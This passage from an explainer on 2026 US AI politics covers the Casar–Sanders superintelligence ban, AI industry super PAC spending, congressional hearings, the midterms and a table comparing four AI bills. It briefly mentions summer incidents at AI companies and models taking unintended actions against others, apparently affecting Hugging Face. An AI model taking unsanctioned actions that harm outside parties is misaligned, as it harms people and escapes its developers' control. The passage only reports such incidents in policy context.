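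Casar aimed his appeal at his own party because of these choices. In August he asked Democrats to reject support from AI industry lobbyists, and predicted that Leading the Future would soon be "as toxic as AIPAC is today." AIPAC is a pro-Israel lobbying group whose super PAC has spent heavily in Democratic primaries. Casar argued that clearly supporting regulation would win voters, "even if it means we don't win over all the money."

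Candidates can refuse direct donations and endorsements, but they cannot stop a super PAC from buying advertisements, because super PACs operate independently of campaigns. Sanders has introduced an Abolish Super PACs Act, which Representative Ro Khanna of California is sponsoring in the House, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI*. Courts have struck down limits on independent political spending since 2010, so the law would probably face a serious constitutional challenge.

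AI money also supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs such candidates. Casar objected to "anti-AI regulation donors," which would not obviously include Anthropic. A party that refused money only from companies it disagreed with would have trouble presenting its refusal as a principle.

### Warren and the Senate

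Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly, Stan reported. She is probably the best-known member of Congress to do so apart from Sanders, and Axios says she is important in shaping the Democrats' plans for 2028. Earlier in the year, she proposed taxing AI companies and data centers. Backing a pause does not mean she supports the permanent ban, and news coverage of the bill a week later did not list her as a cosponsor.

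Other leading Democrats were less specific. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for "decisive action now so that we can slow down," but offered no concrete steps. Former President Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on a plan covering safety, children and job losses. Some progressives would not go as far as Sanders. Khanna, for instance, criticized data centers as "extractive" but did not support Sanders's proposal to stop building them.

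Other members of Congress had proposals that competed with Casar and Sanders's. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce an AI kill switch bill the day after the Assembly, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that, according to senators, none of these proposals was advancing. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

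House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Speaker Johnson wanted a meeting with industry leaders to "work this out together in the same room." Jeffries complained that Republican leaders were sending members home for the last part of September.

The Future of Life Institute also asked for less than Casar did. On September 16, the day after its Assembly, it joined Demand Progress Action, Common Sense Media and other groups in a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). The signers had three main demands:

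- The government should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should have to examine models and their development.
- Congress should let states pass stronger laws.

The groups called this the "minimum threshold" for a federal law, and their main demands did not include a ban or a pause. The institute may still have wanted to ban superintelligence, but a letter like this has to suit all its signers, and Consumer Reports and Common Cause might not have signed one that called for a halt. Still, a senator could satisfy everything the groups listed as essential without supporting Casar's bill.

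### Hearings

The hearings Casar requested in August on the summer's incidents do not appear to have taken place by early December. Sanders organized a Senate briefing on AI dangers the week before the Assembly, but senators cannot compel testimony at a briefing.

In the first week of December, House and Senate committees held public hearings to question Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about whether Nvidia chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any diversion. Members of both parties criticized him harshly, and Hashim and colleagues expected more hearings.

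The Nvidia hearings matter to Casar because his bill relies on export controls. If large numbers of chips can reach China through intermediaries, an American pause would be riskier and inspectors would have more hidden chips to find. But the hearings did not address his original questions about what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done or whether the companies would keep developing AI that improves itself.

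### What the midterms changed

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and will take over in January. Their victory probably helps Casar more than anything else since his speech. Democratic committee chairs can then call the hearings that Johnson did not, and subpoena companies that refuse to hand over their logs. Party leaders will also decide which bills get a vote, and Jeffries has said that he wants to slow AI development.

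Even if a majority in Congress supported Casar's bill, it would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans. Sanders would also have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

The Future of Life Institute considered the election a victory. On November 5 its head of US policy issued a statement titled *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). Without naming any races, he wrote that voters in "both ruby red and navy blue states" had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and had rebuked those who took Silicon Valley's money and lacked "pro-human credentials."

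The earlier primaries do not clearly support him. The results were mixed, and there are too few to show how the spending affected them. Common Dreams gave primary results for three of the five candidates on whom Leading the Future had spent the most by August. Bean and Kingston had won, and Jackson had lost. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and the group's first target, lost his primary before he appeared on the Assembly's program. Valerie Foushee narrowly won hers with help from a super PAC led by an AI safety advocate.

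The Democrats' victory in November is weak evidence too. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since the Second World War except those of 1998 and 2002, so Democrats were likely to do well even if AI had not been an issue. To support Kleinman's claim, the institute would have to count the losses of candidates who favored regulation as well as their wins, and show that they did better than similar candidates who did not favor it.

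He has a better case about the political debate. Politicians in both parties now publicly express worry about AI, and they no longer assume that a federal law should override state laws. In June, a bill had to include such an override to win support from both parties.

### Four bills compared

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft dated June 4, was written mainly by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo a check by an independent organization twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. In exchange, it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

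Safety groups disliked the exchange. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake." Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but would do more harm than good because of its effect on state laws. On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the draft's main provisions on frontier AI as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

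By December, Trahan had revised that bill, and there were two more proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The table compares all three, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, with the bill by Sanders and Casar.

| Bill | License or ban? | Regulator | Power to block models | Effect on state law |
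|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI, then federal charters | New cabinet department | Approval needed before release | No override reported |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Neither; no binding federal safety standards | New body in the Commerce Department | Yes | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | License needed before release | New body in the Commerce Department | Yes | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
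| SAFE AI Act | Binding safety standards | New body in the Commerce Department | Yes, including emergency orders to halt | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

The MONITOR Act comes closest of the three to the licensing system that would follow Casar's pause. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. If so, the White House already controls the release of new models more than its talk of hoaxes implies, and Schiff could argue that he wants to make an existing policy permanent.

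A license for release might not cover models that stay inside a company, such as OpenAI's research model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, so Hugging Face might have been able to claim damages.

The three December bills largely meet the demands in the September 16 letter. All of them provide for independent or government testing, and none overrides stronger state laws. Only the FRONTIER Act lacks binding federal standards. The institute and its partners therefore achieved more in the fall than Casar did, at least on paper.

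### Which of Casar's ideas appear in them?

The December bills resemble the ban proposal in several ways. All of them would let a federal regulator block dangerous models. Like Casar's department, the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would watch models during development, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before release.

Casar's bill and the SAFE AI Act both address AI that does AI research. Casar's bill would ban any system able to "automate or greatly accelerate" that work. The SAFE AI Act would instead let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

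This approach is more flexible than Casar's. A regulator could allow a model that writes most of a company's code but require people to choose and review the experiments. Casar's precursor clause might prohibit the same model for its capabilities. The flexibility would also let a regulator under political pressure set a generous limit or none at all. Casar said in November that he might pursue a narrow bill on self-improving AI, and this part of the SAFE AI Act would give him a starting point.

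The comparison does not show that Casar's bill influenced the others. Trahan's framework is older than his, and politicians have discussed licensing AI for years. Altman suggested a federal licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave legislators a reason to want stronger rules regardless of what Casar said. Jacobs links the two efforts because she introduced the jobs bill with him in August, but that bill did not address blocking models.

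Hashim and colleagues mention no automatic pause or permanent ban on superintelligence in any of the three December bills. Leaving those out may have made it easier to win Republican support, but Maloy, from Utah, is the only Republican backing any of the bills. Obernolte is still talking with Trahan but has not joined her revised bill.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force. If algorithms keep becoming six times more efficient each year, developers will by then need only about a fifteenth as much computing power to match today's models.
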